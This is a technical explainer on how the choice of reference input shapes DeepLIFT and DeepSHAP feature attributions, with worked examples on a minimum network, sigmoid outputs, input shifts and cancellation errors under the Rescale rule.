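# How the reference input shapes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP attributions, and when their linear approximations mislead

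## What DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP compute, and why they need a reference

DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP explain a single prediction of a neural network. Both compare the network's input with a second input, the *reference* (many papers call it a baseline), and divide the difference between the two outputs among the input's features, such as the pixels of an image, the letters of a DNA sequence, or the columns of a patient's record. Each feature's share is its score. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) introduced DeepLIFT, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar et al., 2017) revised its rules. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) combined DeepLIFT with the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, and called the result Deep SHAP. The user chooses the reference, and different choices can give different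 scores for the same prediction.

### Networks, predictions and attributions

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = f(z_j).$$

The sum $z_j$ is the unit's *pre-activation*. The function $f$ is very often the rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The outputs of one layer feed the next, and the last layer gives the prediction, for example a score for "this image shows an eight". Without the nonlinear functions, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, and dividing the credit among the inputs would be easy.

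An *attribution* is a number given to each input feature for its share in one prediction. It differs from sensitivity. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The model is more sensitive to the second investment, where an extra dollar adds about ten times as much as in the first. But if an investor put in \$100,000 and \$1,000, the first investment contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second contributes \$10,000 (the paper prints \$1,000, evidently a slip).

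Those shares already depend on a reference, because we calculated them by comparing the investor with someone who invested nothing. If we instead compare her with someone who put \$90,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the credits become \$10,500 and \$10,000.

### An absent feature still needs a value

A network's weighted sums require a value for every feature, so we can't measure a feature's contribution by running the network without it. We could train a new network without the feature, but it would have different weights, so the explanation would describe several models instead of the one that made the prediction. This would also require a separate network for every subset of features, or 1,024 networks for ten features.

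So "absent" has to mean "set to some other value", the reference value. Ancona and colleagues point out that this value must itself be a possible input, so nothing distinguishes a feature that happens to have it from a feature that is missing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of an image where black means "no information", so the black paint of a car means "no information" too. Those pixels might matter a lot for the prediction and still receive no credit, because switching a feature between its actual value and its reference value changes nothing when the two are equal.

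Tabular data has the same problem, though it is harder to see. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) notes that an all-zeros reference gives zero credit to any binary feature whose value is 0. If the features record whether each symptom is present (1) or absent (0), the lack of a fever gets no credit even when it ruled out an infection. And if a feature codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is one of the categories. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) uses this case to argue that what counts as missing depends on the domain.

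One argument for using zero as a neutral reference is that an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero in a network without biases whose nonlinear functions pass through the origin. Ancona and colleagues report that the output is often near zero even with biases, though they call the choice reasonable but arbitrary. For tabular data, however, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) states that a neutral point rarely exists and that the choice among zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attributions.

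A near-zero output is also a weak test of whether a reference is neutral. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which concerns medical images and a related method, integrated gradients, separates two requirements. A reference has "basic missingness" if the model detects almost no evidence for the class in it. It has "semantic missingness" if it is also a plausible image that closely resembles the one under study, minus the evidence. An all-black scan could have basic missingness, but it would lack semantic missingness because it isn't a plausible scan. The same ambiguity about what counts as absence arises in any method that uses a reference to represent it.

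### Dividing the difference: the Shapley value

With a reference value standing in for each absent feature, one can run the network on inputs that mix actual and reference values. One starts from the reference, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in output when it is switched. The result usually depends on the order, so one averages over all orders to get the *single-reference Shapley value*. Lloyd Shapley devised the averaging in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley.

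In symbols, let $x$ be the input, $x'$ the reference, $N$ the set of $n$ features, and $v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$ the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. Then feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

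For $f(a, b) = \min(a, b)$, the output is 2 at the input (3, 2) and 0 at the reference (0, 0), so the attributions to $a$ and $b$ must sum to 2.

- Switch $a$ first: the output goes from min(0, 0) = 0 to min(3, 0) = 0, then to min(3, 2) = 2. Feature $a$ gets 0 and $b$ gets 2.
- Switch $b$ first: the output goes from 0 to min(0, 2) = 0, then to 2. Feature $b$ gets 0 and $a$ gets 2.

The averages are 1 and 1. (Readers who go to Sundararajan and Najmi will find credits of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1) with the same reference. Their own definition gives 0.5 each.)

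The Shapley value is attractive because it is the only way to divide credit that has all four of these properties: the credits add up to the whole difference, a feature that never affects the output gets no credit, interchangeable features get equal credit, and the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of the credits for each. But the proof of uniqueness takes the function $v$ as given, and $v$ includes the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi's main complaint is that there are many ways to define $v$ for a model, they give very different results, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which one to use. We can therefore judge an approximation against the exact Shapley value only after someone has fixed the reference.

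The formula also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the output for all $2^n$ mixtures. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about twenty features, and even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784.

### Why the gradient was not enough

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature takes much less computation. It is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes by a tiny amount, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every feature. But the gradient is unreliable when the output saturates. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, a hidden unit $h = \max(0,\, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$ and an output $y = 1 - h$. The output rises with the inputs until they sum to 1, then stays at 1 as they grow further.

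At the input (1, 1), both gradients are zero because a small change to either input leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular refinement, still gives zero. Deleting one input at a time also gives zero, since the output remains 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). All three methods therefore assign no importance to either input, even though removing both would lower the output to 0. Comparing with the reference (0, 0) gives both inputs credit. Whichever input is switched on first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each input one half. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions.

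The 2016 preprint illustrates this with a ReLU that outputs 2 on the reference (0, 0) and 0 on the input (−1, −1), which lowers the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients at (−1, −1) are zero because the unit is off, even though switching it off caused the drop. Shrikumar and colleagues assign one third of the −0.4 change to the first input and two thirds to the second.

Saturation is a good argument against using the gradient at a single point, but a weaker one for choosing DeepLIFT, because integrated gradients also avoids the problem. That method averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, which takes more computation. Saturation also doesn't always cause failures. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and they took this as a sign that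 saturation failures are not common on that dataset.

### What the two methods set out to do

DeepLIFT aims at credit for finite differences at roughly the cost of a gradient. It runs the network on the input and on the reference and records, for every unit, the *difference-from-reference*, written Δ. It then works backward from the output in one pass and passes each unit's difference on to whatever fed the unit, using a finite slope where ordinary backpropagation would use a derivative. The contributions must satisfy

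$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t,$$

a requirement that Shrikumar and colleagues call *summation-to-delta*: the credits add up to the output's difference-from-reference. They regard the choice of reference as critical, leave it to knowledge of the domain, and suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For the digits they chose an all-zero image, because the background of those images is zero. They also note that, if "including" a feature means setting it to its actual value instead of its reference value, DeepLIFT is a fast approximation of the Shapley values.

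Lundberg and Lee define a feature's SHAP value as its Shapley value when $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$. That expectation is hard to compute, but if the features are independent and the model is linear, it is enough to set the unknown features to their averages. If its reference is taken to be the average input, DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values under the same two assumptions. DeepSHAP replaces DeepLIFT's slopes, which Lundberg and Lee consider intuitive but heuristic, with slopes derived from exact Shapley values of small components, such as a single nonlinear unit or a maximum. Chaining the components together is still an approximation. Because deep networks are not linear, their output at the average input is in general not their average output. DeepSHAP as people now use it therefore averages over a *background set* of many references. It approximates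 the *interventional Shapley value*, which is the mean of the single-reference Shapley values over that set.

### Three effects of a reference

Sarpong and Commey summarise the reference's role as the question "Compared to what?" The table below shows how much the choice of reference changes the credits for the minimum function. Every row uses the same model and the same input, (3, 2), and all credits are exact Shapley values.

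| Reference | Output at reference | Difference to explain | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Even the signs of the attributions change with the reference, because the input is higher than (0, 0) in both features and lower than (5, 5) in both. Every row is still correct. This dependence on the reference can be useful. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, such as age, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant could change.

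The reference also determines the slopes that DeepLIFT uses inside the network, and therefore the *approximation error*, the gap between the score and the exact Shapley value for the same reference. For example, a small network can compute the minimum as $a - \max(0,\, a - b)$. With the reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT's simpler rule for nonlinear units, the Rescale rule, assigns 0 to $a$ and 2 to $b$, while the exact Shapley values are both 1. The scores still satisfy summation-to-delta, so checking their total cannot reveal the error. Sarpong and Commey describe the version of DeepSHAP that extends the Rescale rule as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single reference. That claim is not true in general, because this network has only such layers and the scores are still wrong.

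With the reference at (3, 0) instead, the Rescale scores are still 0 and 2, but now they are exactly right. The scores stayed the same even though the correct answer changed, so scores can be stable under a change of reference without being accurate.

Using many references also introduces sampling noise. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) describes the usual practice for Shapley values, which is to approximate the average over a whole distribution of references with the mean over a finite number of reference points. Suppose half of a population sits at (0, 0) and half at (5, 5). The exact average credits for the input (3, 2) are 0 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$. A single random reference gives either (1, 1) or (−1, −2), both far from the exact average. A hundred independent draws reduce the typical deviation to 0.1 for $a$ and 0.15 for $b$.

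Drawing more references reduces only this sampling noise. If the score for each reference has an approximation error, the average may still converge to a wrong value. If the reference population was poorly chosen, the average describes a comparison that isn't relevant to the reader's question. Changing the reference can change both the comparison and the approximation error. Separating these two effects requires computing the exact Shapley values for both references, which is feasible only when there are few features or groups of features.

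## How DeepLIFT turns a reference into feature credit

DeepLIFT runs the network once on the reference and once on the input, and Shrikumar and colleagues define a hidden unit's reference value as the value it takes in the first of these runs. The user therefore picks values only for the input features, and the network supplies the rest. The program stores every unit's pre-activation $z_j$ and output $x_j$ from both runs and subtracts. With a prime for values on the reference,

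$$\Delta z_j = z_j - z'_j, \qquad \Delta x_j = x_j - x'_j.$$

It then works backward from the output, with one rule for weighted sums and another for nonlinear functions.

### The Linear rule and the Rescale rule

Weighted sums are the easy part. Subtracting $z'_j$ from $z_j$ removes the bias and leaves

$$\Delta z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,\Delta x_i,$$

so input $i$ contributes $w_{ji}\,\Delta x_i$. This is the *Linear rule*. A contribution divided by the difference it came from is a *multiplier*,

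$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x},$$

which is DeepLIFT's counterpart of a partial derivative. For a weighted sum the multiplier is just the weight.

A nonlinear function such as the ReLU has a single input, its pre-activation, and that input must receive the whole change in the function's output. The *Rescale rule* therefore sets the multiplier to

$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}.$$

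This is the slope of the straight line through the points on the curve of $f$ at the reference's pre-activation and the input's. The ordinary gradient uses only the tangent at $z$.

For a ReLU, the slope equals the fraction of the interval between $z'$ and $z$ that lies above zero. The slope is 1 if both ends are positive and 0 if both are negative. If $z' = -4$ and $z = 1$, one fifth of the interval is positive and the slope is 0.2. A new reference changes $z'$ at the hidden units, so it can change the slope at every one of them. A ReLU's slope stays the same only if the old and new $z'$ are both on the same side of zero as $z$. Sigmoid and tanh curves bend everywhere, so practically every slope changes at those units.

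Together, the two rules divide a unit's credit in proportion to the terms $w_{ji}\,\Delta x_i$. In a 2016 example from Shrikumar and colleagues, both inputs move from 0 to −1 and switch off a ReLU. The inputs receive one-third and two-thirds of the credit, which follows from the rules if the second weight is twice the first.

The slope is also the average of the derivative $f'$ over the interval from $z'$ to $z$, which is how Ancona and colleagues connect DeepLIFT to integrated gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the two methods give identical credit within one layer. This is because a weighted sum of the input's features moves at a constant rate from $z'$ to $z$ as the input moves along the straight line from the reference, so averaging the gradient along the line gives exactly the Rescale slope. Deeper in the network,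 the pre-activations don't generally move at a constant rate, so the two methods can give different credit.

### Chaining the multipliers

Suppose the features $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed the output $t$. The chain rule for multipliers is

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\; m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}.$$

DeepLIFT finds a feature's total multiplier by multiplying the multipliers along each route from the feature to the output, then adding up the results. The feature's score is this total times its difference-from-reference $\Delta x_i$. The rule for combining multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, so a programmer can run standard backpropagation and replace only the derivative of each nonlinear function, as Ancona and colleagues point out. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

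Summation-to-delta follows in one line. If the rule for each step distributes exactly the difference it receives, then

$$\sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t} \Bigl(\sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\,\Delta x_i\Bigr) = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta t,$$

and the same step repeats for every further layer. The Linear rule meets the condition because the bias cancels, and the Rescale rule meets it by construction.

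Neither rule covers a unit that multiplies two varying quantities, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues use $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ as their counterexample. With the input (3, 2) and the reference (0, 0), using the ordinary gradient for the product gives scores of 4 and 4. These add up to 8, but the output rises only from 0 to 4. The source code of Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, now includes an extra rule that splits a product symmetrically between its two factors, which changes the scores to 2 and 2.

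### The minimum function under three references

The small network that computes the minimum comes from Shrikumar and colleagues. With its inputs named $i_1$ and $i_2$, it is

$$h = i_1 - i_2, \qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad o = i_1 - r.$$

At the input (3, 2), $h = 1$, $r = 1$ and $o = 2$. Let $m$ be the Rescale slope of the ReLU. Feature $i_1$ reaches the output by two routes. The direct one has weight 1, and the one through the ReLU has weight 1, slope $m$ and weight −1, so the total multiplier is $1 - m$. Feature $i_2$ has only the second route, with weight −1, slope $m$ and weight −1, so its multiplier is $m$. The scores are

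$$C_{i_1} = (1 - m)\,\Delta i_1, \qquad C_{i_2} = m\,\Delta i_2, \qquad m = \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta h}.$$

| Reference | $h'$ | $r'$ | $\Delta h$ | $\Delta r$ | Slope $m$ | Credit to $i_1$ | Credit to $i_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| (0, 4) | −4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 0 × (−1) = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

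The output is 0 at all three references, so the contributions in every row must add up to 2, and they do. Changing the reference from (0, 0) to (0, 4) puts $i_2$ at 2 below its reference instead of 2 above it. It also lowers the slope from 1 to 0.2, because the ReLU is now off for most of the interval between the reference and actual pre-activations. Keeping the old slope would give contributions of 0 and −2, which add up to −2 instead of 2.

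Going from (0, 0) to (4, 0) flips the sign of $\Delta i_1$ but leaves the scores alone, since a slope of 1 makes the two routes from $i_1$ cancel whatever $\Delta i_1$ is. The exact Shapley values for the three rows are (1, 1), (2.5, −0.5) and (0, 2), so the approximation error is large in the first row, small in the second and absent in the third. (DeepLIFT's other rule for nonlinear units, RevealCancel, gives the correct 1 and 1 in the first row.)

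With the reference (3, 4), $i_1$ equals its reference value. Then $h' = -1$ and $r' = 0$, so $\Delta h = 2$, $\Delta r = 1$ and $m = 0.5$. Feature $i_1$ has a multiplier of 0.5, but its score is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Feature $i_2$ gets 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is the full drop in output from 3 to 2. In any network, a feature that equals its reference value gets a score of zero, because the last step multiplies by the feature's difference from its reference value.

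A reference of (2, 1) causes a different problem. Both features differ from the input (3, 2), but $h' = h = 1$, so the slope is 0/0. Shrikumar and colleagues switch to the ordinary derivative when a pre-activation is close to its reference value. Captum's *DeepLift* documentation gives a default threshold of $10^{-10}$ for the PyTorch version. Here, the choice of slope $m$ determines the entire split, because the scores are $1 - m$ and $m$, which add up to the correct total of 1 for any $m$. The derivative at $h = 1$ is 1, which gives (0, 1), the exact Shapley values. A program that set the undefined slope to zero would give (1, 0) instead.

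How a function is coded can affect the scores as much as the reference does, even when the output is the same for every input. With the reference (0, 0), if a model calls PyTorch's built-in minimum on two varying inputs, Captum's current code averages over the two orders of switching the inputs from their reference values to their actual values, and gives (1, 1). If the model computes the same minimum through a ReLU, as above, the Rescale rule gives (0, 2).

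### When a zero reference gives gradient × input

The first row of the table also equals gradient times input. At (3, 2), the gradient of the minimum is 0 for $i_1$ and 1 for $i_2$, so multiplying by the input gives 0 and 2. The two methods always agree for a certain class of networks.

Suppose the reference is all zeros, no unit has a bias, and every nonlinear function satisfies $f(0) = 0$. Such a network outputs zero on an all-zero input, and the same holds for every unit inside it. With $z' = 0$ and $f(z') = 0$ everywhere, the Rescale slope becomes

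$$m = \frac{f(z)}{z}.$$

If $f$ is the ReLU, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$, the same as the derivative. (At $z = 0$ the ratio is undefined, and the program uses the derivative instead.) Every multiplier then equals the corresponding derivative, $\Delta x_i$ equals $x_i$, and the DeepLIFT score is gradient × input. The derivation needs a zero reference, zero biases and either a ReLU or a leaky ReLU. A leaky ReLU has a small constant slope below zero, so $f(z)/z = f'(z)$ holds there too, but the equality fails for tanh.

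Ancona and colleagues derive this result through a third method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which sends the output backward instead of its difference from a reference. They show that one common version of LRP equals gradient × input if all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, and equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no additive biases and $f(0) = 0$. DeepLIFT equals gradient × input only where both sets of conditions hold.

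It is easy to lose some of these conditions on the way. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, cite Ancona and colleagues for the claim that Rescale with a zero reference coincides with gradient × input whenever the activation function passes through the origin. One-unit networks are enough to refute that version:

- For $\tanh(x)$ at $x = 2$, DeepLIFT gives 0.96, the full change in output. The derivative there is about 0.07, so gradient × input gives 0.14.
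- For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 11$, the output rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale slope is 1/11 and DeepLIFT gives 1. Gradient × input gives 11. Shrikumar and colleagues use this unit to show that the gradient's credit jumps from 0 to 10 as $x$ crosses 10, with an offsetting −10 on the bias, while DeepLIFT's credit grows smoothly from 0.

A year later, the same two researchers state the conditions correctly in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024), requiring only ReLU activations, zero bias vectors and a zero baseline.

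Most trained networks have biases, so the equivalence is at best approximate. With a zero reference, a first-layer unit's reference pre-activation is its bias $b$. DeepLIFT and the gradient use the same slope for that unit if $b$ has the same sign as $z$, the pre-activation on the actual input, and different slopes if the signs differ. The units whose sign changes are also the ones where DeepLIFT can improve on the gradient. A ReLU network without biases is exactly linear along the line from zero to the input (doubling the input doubles every unit's activation), so no unit can saturate along that line, and integrated gradients would also give the same scores. The network that motivated DeepLIFT, with its hidden unit $\max(0,\,1 - i_1 - i_2)$, saturates only because that unit has a bias of 1.

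### Explaining the logit or the probability

A classifier usually ends in a sigmoid or a softmax, which turns unbounded scores (*logits*) into probabilities. DeepLIFT can start its backward pass from either the logits or the probabilities, and the choice changes the attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example $o = \sigma(y)$, with $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the reference (0, 0), where the output is 0.5.

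| Input | Logit $y$ | Output $o$ | Slope of the sigmoid | Credits for the logit | Credits for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 50 | ≈ 1 | 0.5 / 50 = 0.01 | 50 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| (100, 100) | 200 | ≈ 1 | 0.5 / 200 = 0.0025 | 100 and 100 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the second case, feature $x_1$ raises the logit twice as much as in the first, but its credit for the probability halves from 0.5 to 0.25. This is because the probability can rise by only 0.5, and that rise is now split between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading when comparing scores across inputs, so they explain the logit instead. (Their text says that the second output is "still very close to 0", but it must be close to 1, because the two contributions of 0.25 they report add up to the rise from 0.5 to 1.)

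A final sigmoid has one input, so under the Rescale rule every probability credit is the corresponding logit credit times the same positive number, $\Delta o / \Delta y$. The ranking of features within one prediction therefore can't change, but comparisons between inputs or between references can. If the reference in this example had a logit of 10 instead of 0, its probability would already be 0.99995, and the credits for the probability at (100, 100) would add up to less than 0.0001, against 190 for the logit. Someone who explains probabilities using several references may therefore see scores shrink to almost nothing merely because one of the references already produced a confident prediction.

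Koenen and Wright's innsight package skips the last activation function by default, while Captum computes attributions for whatever the model returns. The example in Captum's documentation uses an image classifier that returns class probabilities. The two packages can therefore give quite different attribution scores for the same classifier, even with the same method and reference.

With a softmax, explaining the logit creates a complication of its own. The softmax compares each class's logit with all the others, so adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. A feature that raises all the logits equally has done nothing for the prediction, but it gets a large credit for each logit. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over the $n$ classes. If $C_k$ is the feature's contribution to the logit of class $k$, the normalised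 contribution is

$$\tilde{C}_k = C_k - \bar{C}, \qquad \bar{C} = \frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}{n}.$$

After normalisation, a feature that contributes 5 to each of three classes scores 0 for each, and one that contributes 6, 3 and 0 scores 3, 0 and −3. The normalised scores add up to the change in the class's logit minus the change in the average logit, so any check of the total has to use that difference. Normalisation doesn't change the difference between two classes' scores, so a user who wants to know why the network preferred an eight to a three can subtract one set of unnormalised scores from the other.

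### Adding a constant to every input

The number zero means something only relative to an encoding. A grey-scale image may run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or from −1 to 0, and a network can work equally well with either. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into an experiment. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits encoded from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with a constant $m = -1$ added to every pixel. The second network has the same weights, and its first-layer biases absorb the shift:

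$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^{\top}(x + m) + b_2 = w^{\top}x + b_1.$$

The two networks therefore have identical pre-activations, predictions and gradients, and both classify 98.3% of digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable attribution method should give both networks the same heat map, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

Raw gradients passed and gradient × input failed, as one would expect, since the input itself had changed. Two methods that use a reference passed or failed depending on which one they had:

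| Method | Reference | Same heat map after the shift by −1? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | all zeros | no |
| Integrated gradients | black image (lowest pixel value in the data) | yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | zero, as in LRP | no |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | estimated from the data (PatternAttribution) | yes |

The black image passed because Kindermans and colleagues determined the lowest pixel value after the shift, so the reference moved with the data. They then added a picture of a checkered box to every digit instead of a uniform constant. Both references for integrated gradients failed, and the checkered pattern appeared in the heat maps. Only the PatternAttribution version of deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that picks a reference point for each unit, still passed.

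Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but its behavior follows from the algebra above. If the user shifts the reference too, from $x'$ to $x' + m$, the reference's first-layer pre-activations stay the same, and so do all the stored reference values and slopes. The differences $\Delta x_i$ are also unchanged, so the scores are too. This holds for any shift, including a uniform constant or a checkered box. For the checkered digits, the shifted version of a black image is the checkered pattern itself, which they did not try as a reference.

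If the user leaves the reference at zero in the new encoding, it corresponds to $-m$ in the old one. For $m = -1$, that is an image of all ones, so DeepLIFT would compare the digit with a white image instead of a black one. The fully white pixels of the pen stroke would get no credit because they would equal their reference value. All of the credit would go to the background and the grey edges.

The same thing happens in the minimum network if someone records $i_2 - 4$ instead of $i_2$ and adjusts the biases to match. The input (3, 2) becomes (3, −2), and the network still outputs 2. But a zero reference now corresponds to (0, 4) in the original coordinates, so the scores change from (0, 2) to (2.4, −0.4).

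In both cases the user has unintentionally changed both the question and the slopes. Sampling does not contribute to the change. Koenen and Wright (2023) list DeepLIFT among the methods that are not invariant to constant shifts, citing Kindermans and colleagues among others. This is correct for a reference that stays at zero, but DeepLIFT is invariant when the reference shifts with the data. They offer DeepSHAP as one remedy, which works because a background set drawn from the preprocessed data has also been shifted.

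Such shifts are routine, as when standardising a table subtracts each column's mean and so makes an all-zeros reference the average case. Koenen and Wright (2024) show how this changes the scores, using integrated gradients on simulated data in which one feature has a mean of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. The feature's average credit should be about 2 with a reference of zero but about 0 with the mean as the reference, so a feature that looked important for most cases can look irrelevant. DeepLIFT's Linear rule gives the same credits for an effect this simple, so approximation error does not cause the difference.

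Even on MNIST, "a zero reference" has meant two different images. For Shrikumar and colleagues, it was the black background. Ancona and colleagues scaled the same digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, so zero was a uniform mid-grey. Captum uses zero by default, whatever the encoding. The safe procedure is to choose the reference in the original units, as an actual image or patient record, and then preprocess it the same way as the input.

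## When inputs cancel each other inside a unit

The Rescale rule applies one slope to everything that enters a unit, so it can produce badly wrong attributions when one input raises the unit's input while another lowers it. The minimum network is a simple example, with a single nonlinear unit $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$.

With input (3, 2) and reference (0, 0), feature $i_1$ contributes +3 to the ReLU's pre-activation and $i_2$ contributes −2, for a total of 1. The slope is 1, so Rescale credits $i_1$ with +3 of the ReLU's output $r$ and $i_2$ with −2. But $i_2$ lowers that output by 2 only if $i_1$ has already changed from 0 to 3. If $i_2$ changes first, the pre-activation falls from 0 to −2 and the ReLU's output stays at 0. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives +2 for $i_1$ and −1 for $i_2$. The network's output is $i_1 - r$, so the correct credits are 3 − 2 = 1 for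 $i_1$ and 1 for $i_2$, whereas Rescale gives 3 − 3 = 0 and 2.

Shrikumar and colleagues use this example to criticize their own rule, calling the result misleading because it ignores this dependency. They add that integrated gradients also assigns all the credit to one of the two inputs.

### The same input under other references

The size of the error in the scores depends on the reference. Two new references, (0, 1) and (0, 10), help show why. The input is still (3, 2), and the output at every reference is 0.

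| Reference | $i_1$ adds to the pre-activation | $i_2$ adds to the pre-activation | Rescale scores | Exact Shapley values | Error per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +3 | −2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | +3 | −1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0, 4) | +3 | +2 | (2.4, −0.4) | (2.5, −0.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 10) | +3 | +8 | (2.73, −0.73) | (2.5, −0.5) | 0.23 |
| (4, 0) | −1 | −2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 |

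With the reference (4, 0), the pre-activation is 4, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which features have changed from their reference values. All four values are positive, and the ReLU is linear over positive values, so a single slope describes the unit in every case.

Both inputs raise the unit's pre-activation at (0, 4) and (0, 10), so the errors there don't come from cancellation. At (0, 4), the pre-activation starts at −4, and neither +3 nor +2 is enough to switch the unit on alone. The two features are equally necessary for the ReLU's output of 1, so each should be credited with half of it. Rescale instead splits the output 3 to 2, in proportion to how much each input raises the pre-activation. At (0, 10) the split is 3 to 8, which is further from equal, so the error is larger.

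In the row for (0, 1), the inputs oppose each other and the unit switches on partway, and Rescale is exactly right only by coincidence.

A simple check works for any ReLU that takes the features directly. The lowest pre-activation that a mixture of actual and reference values can reach is $z'$ plus all the negative contributions, and the highest is $z'$ plus all the positive ones. The Rescale credits for that unit are exact if both are on the same side of zero, but may be wrong if they are on opposite sides.

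### The jump at the bend

With the reference (0, 0), the scores are also unstable. A change of 0.02 in one input is enough to move all the credit from one feature to the other:

| Reference and method | Input (1.99, 2) | Input (2.01, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), Rescale | (1.99, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 0), exact | (0.995, 0.995) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 4), Rescale | (1.99, 0) | (2.005, −0.005) |
| (0, 4), exact | (1.99, 0) | (2.005, −0.005) |

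The jump occurs because the reference (0, 0) puts the ReLU's pre-activation at exactly zero, where the function bends. The Rescale slope is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)/h$, which is 1 for any positive $h$, however small, and 0 for any negative $h$. With the reference (0, 4), the slope is 0 for negative $h$ and $h/(h + 4)$ for positive $h$, so it rises gradually from zero.

A reference near the bend can also cause trouble. With the reference (0, 0.01), the slope is $h/(h + 0.01)$ for positive $h$. The slope is continuous, but it climbs from 0 to 0.91 as $h$ goes from 0 to 0.1. The scores change from (2, 0) at the input (2, 2) to about (0.19, 1.81) at (2.1, 2), which is still a jump in practice.

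This is in tension with Shrikumar and colleagues' argument that the difference-from-reference is continuous, "allowing DeepLIFT to avoid discontinuities caused by bias terms." The claim holds for their example, the one-input unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, because the score there is the change in the unit's output.

The argument fails with two inputs. The slope $\Delta r / \Delta h$ is a ratio of continuous quantities, so it can jump where $\Delta h$ passes through zero. When the inputs cancel, $\Delta h$ passes through zero while $\Delta i_1$ and $\Delta i_2$ are still large, so the jump in the slope makes the scores jump too.

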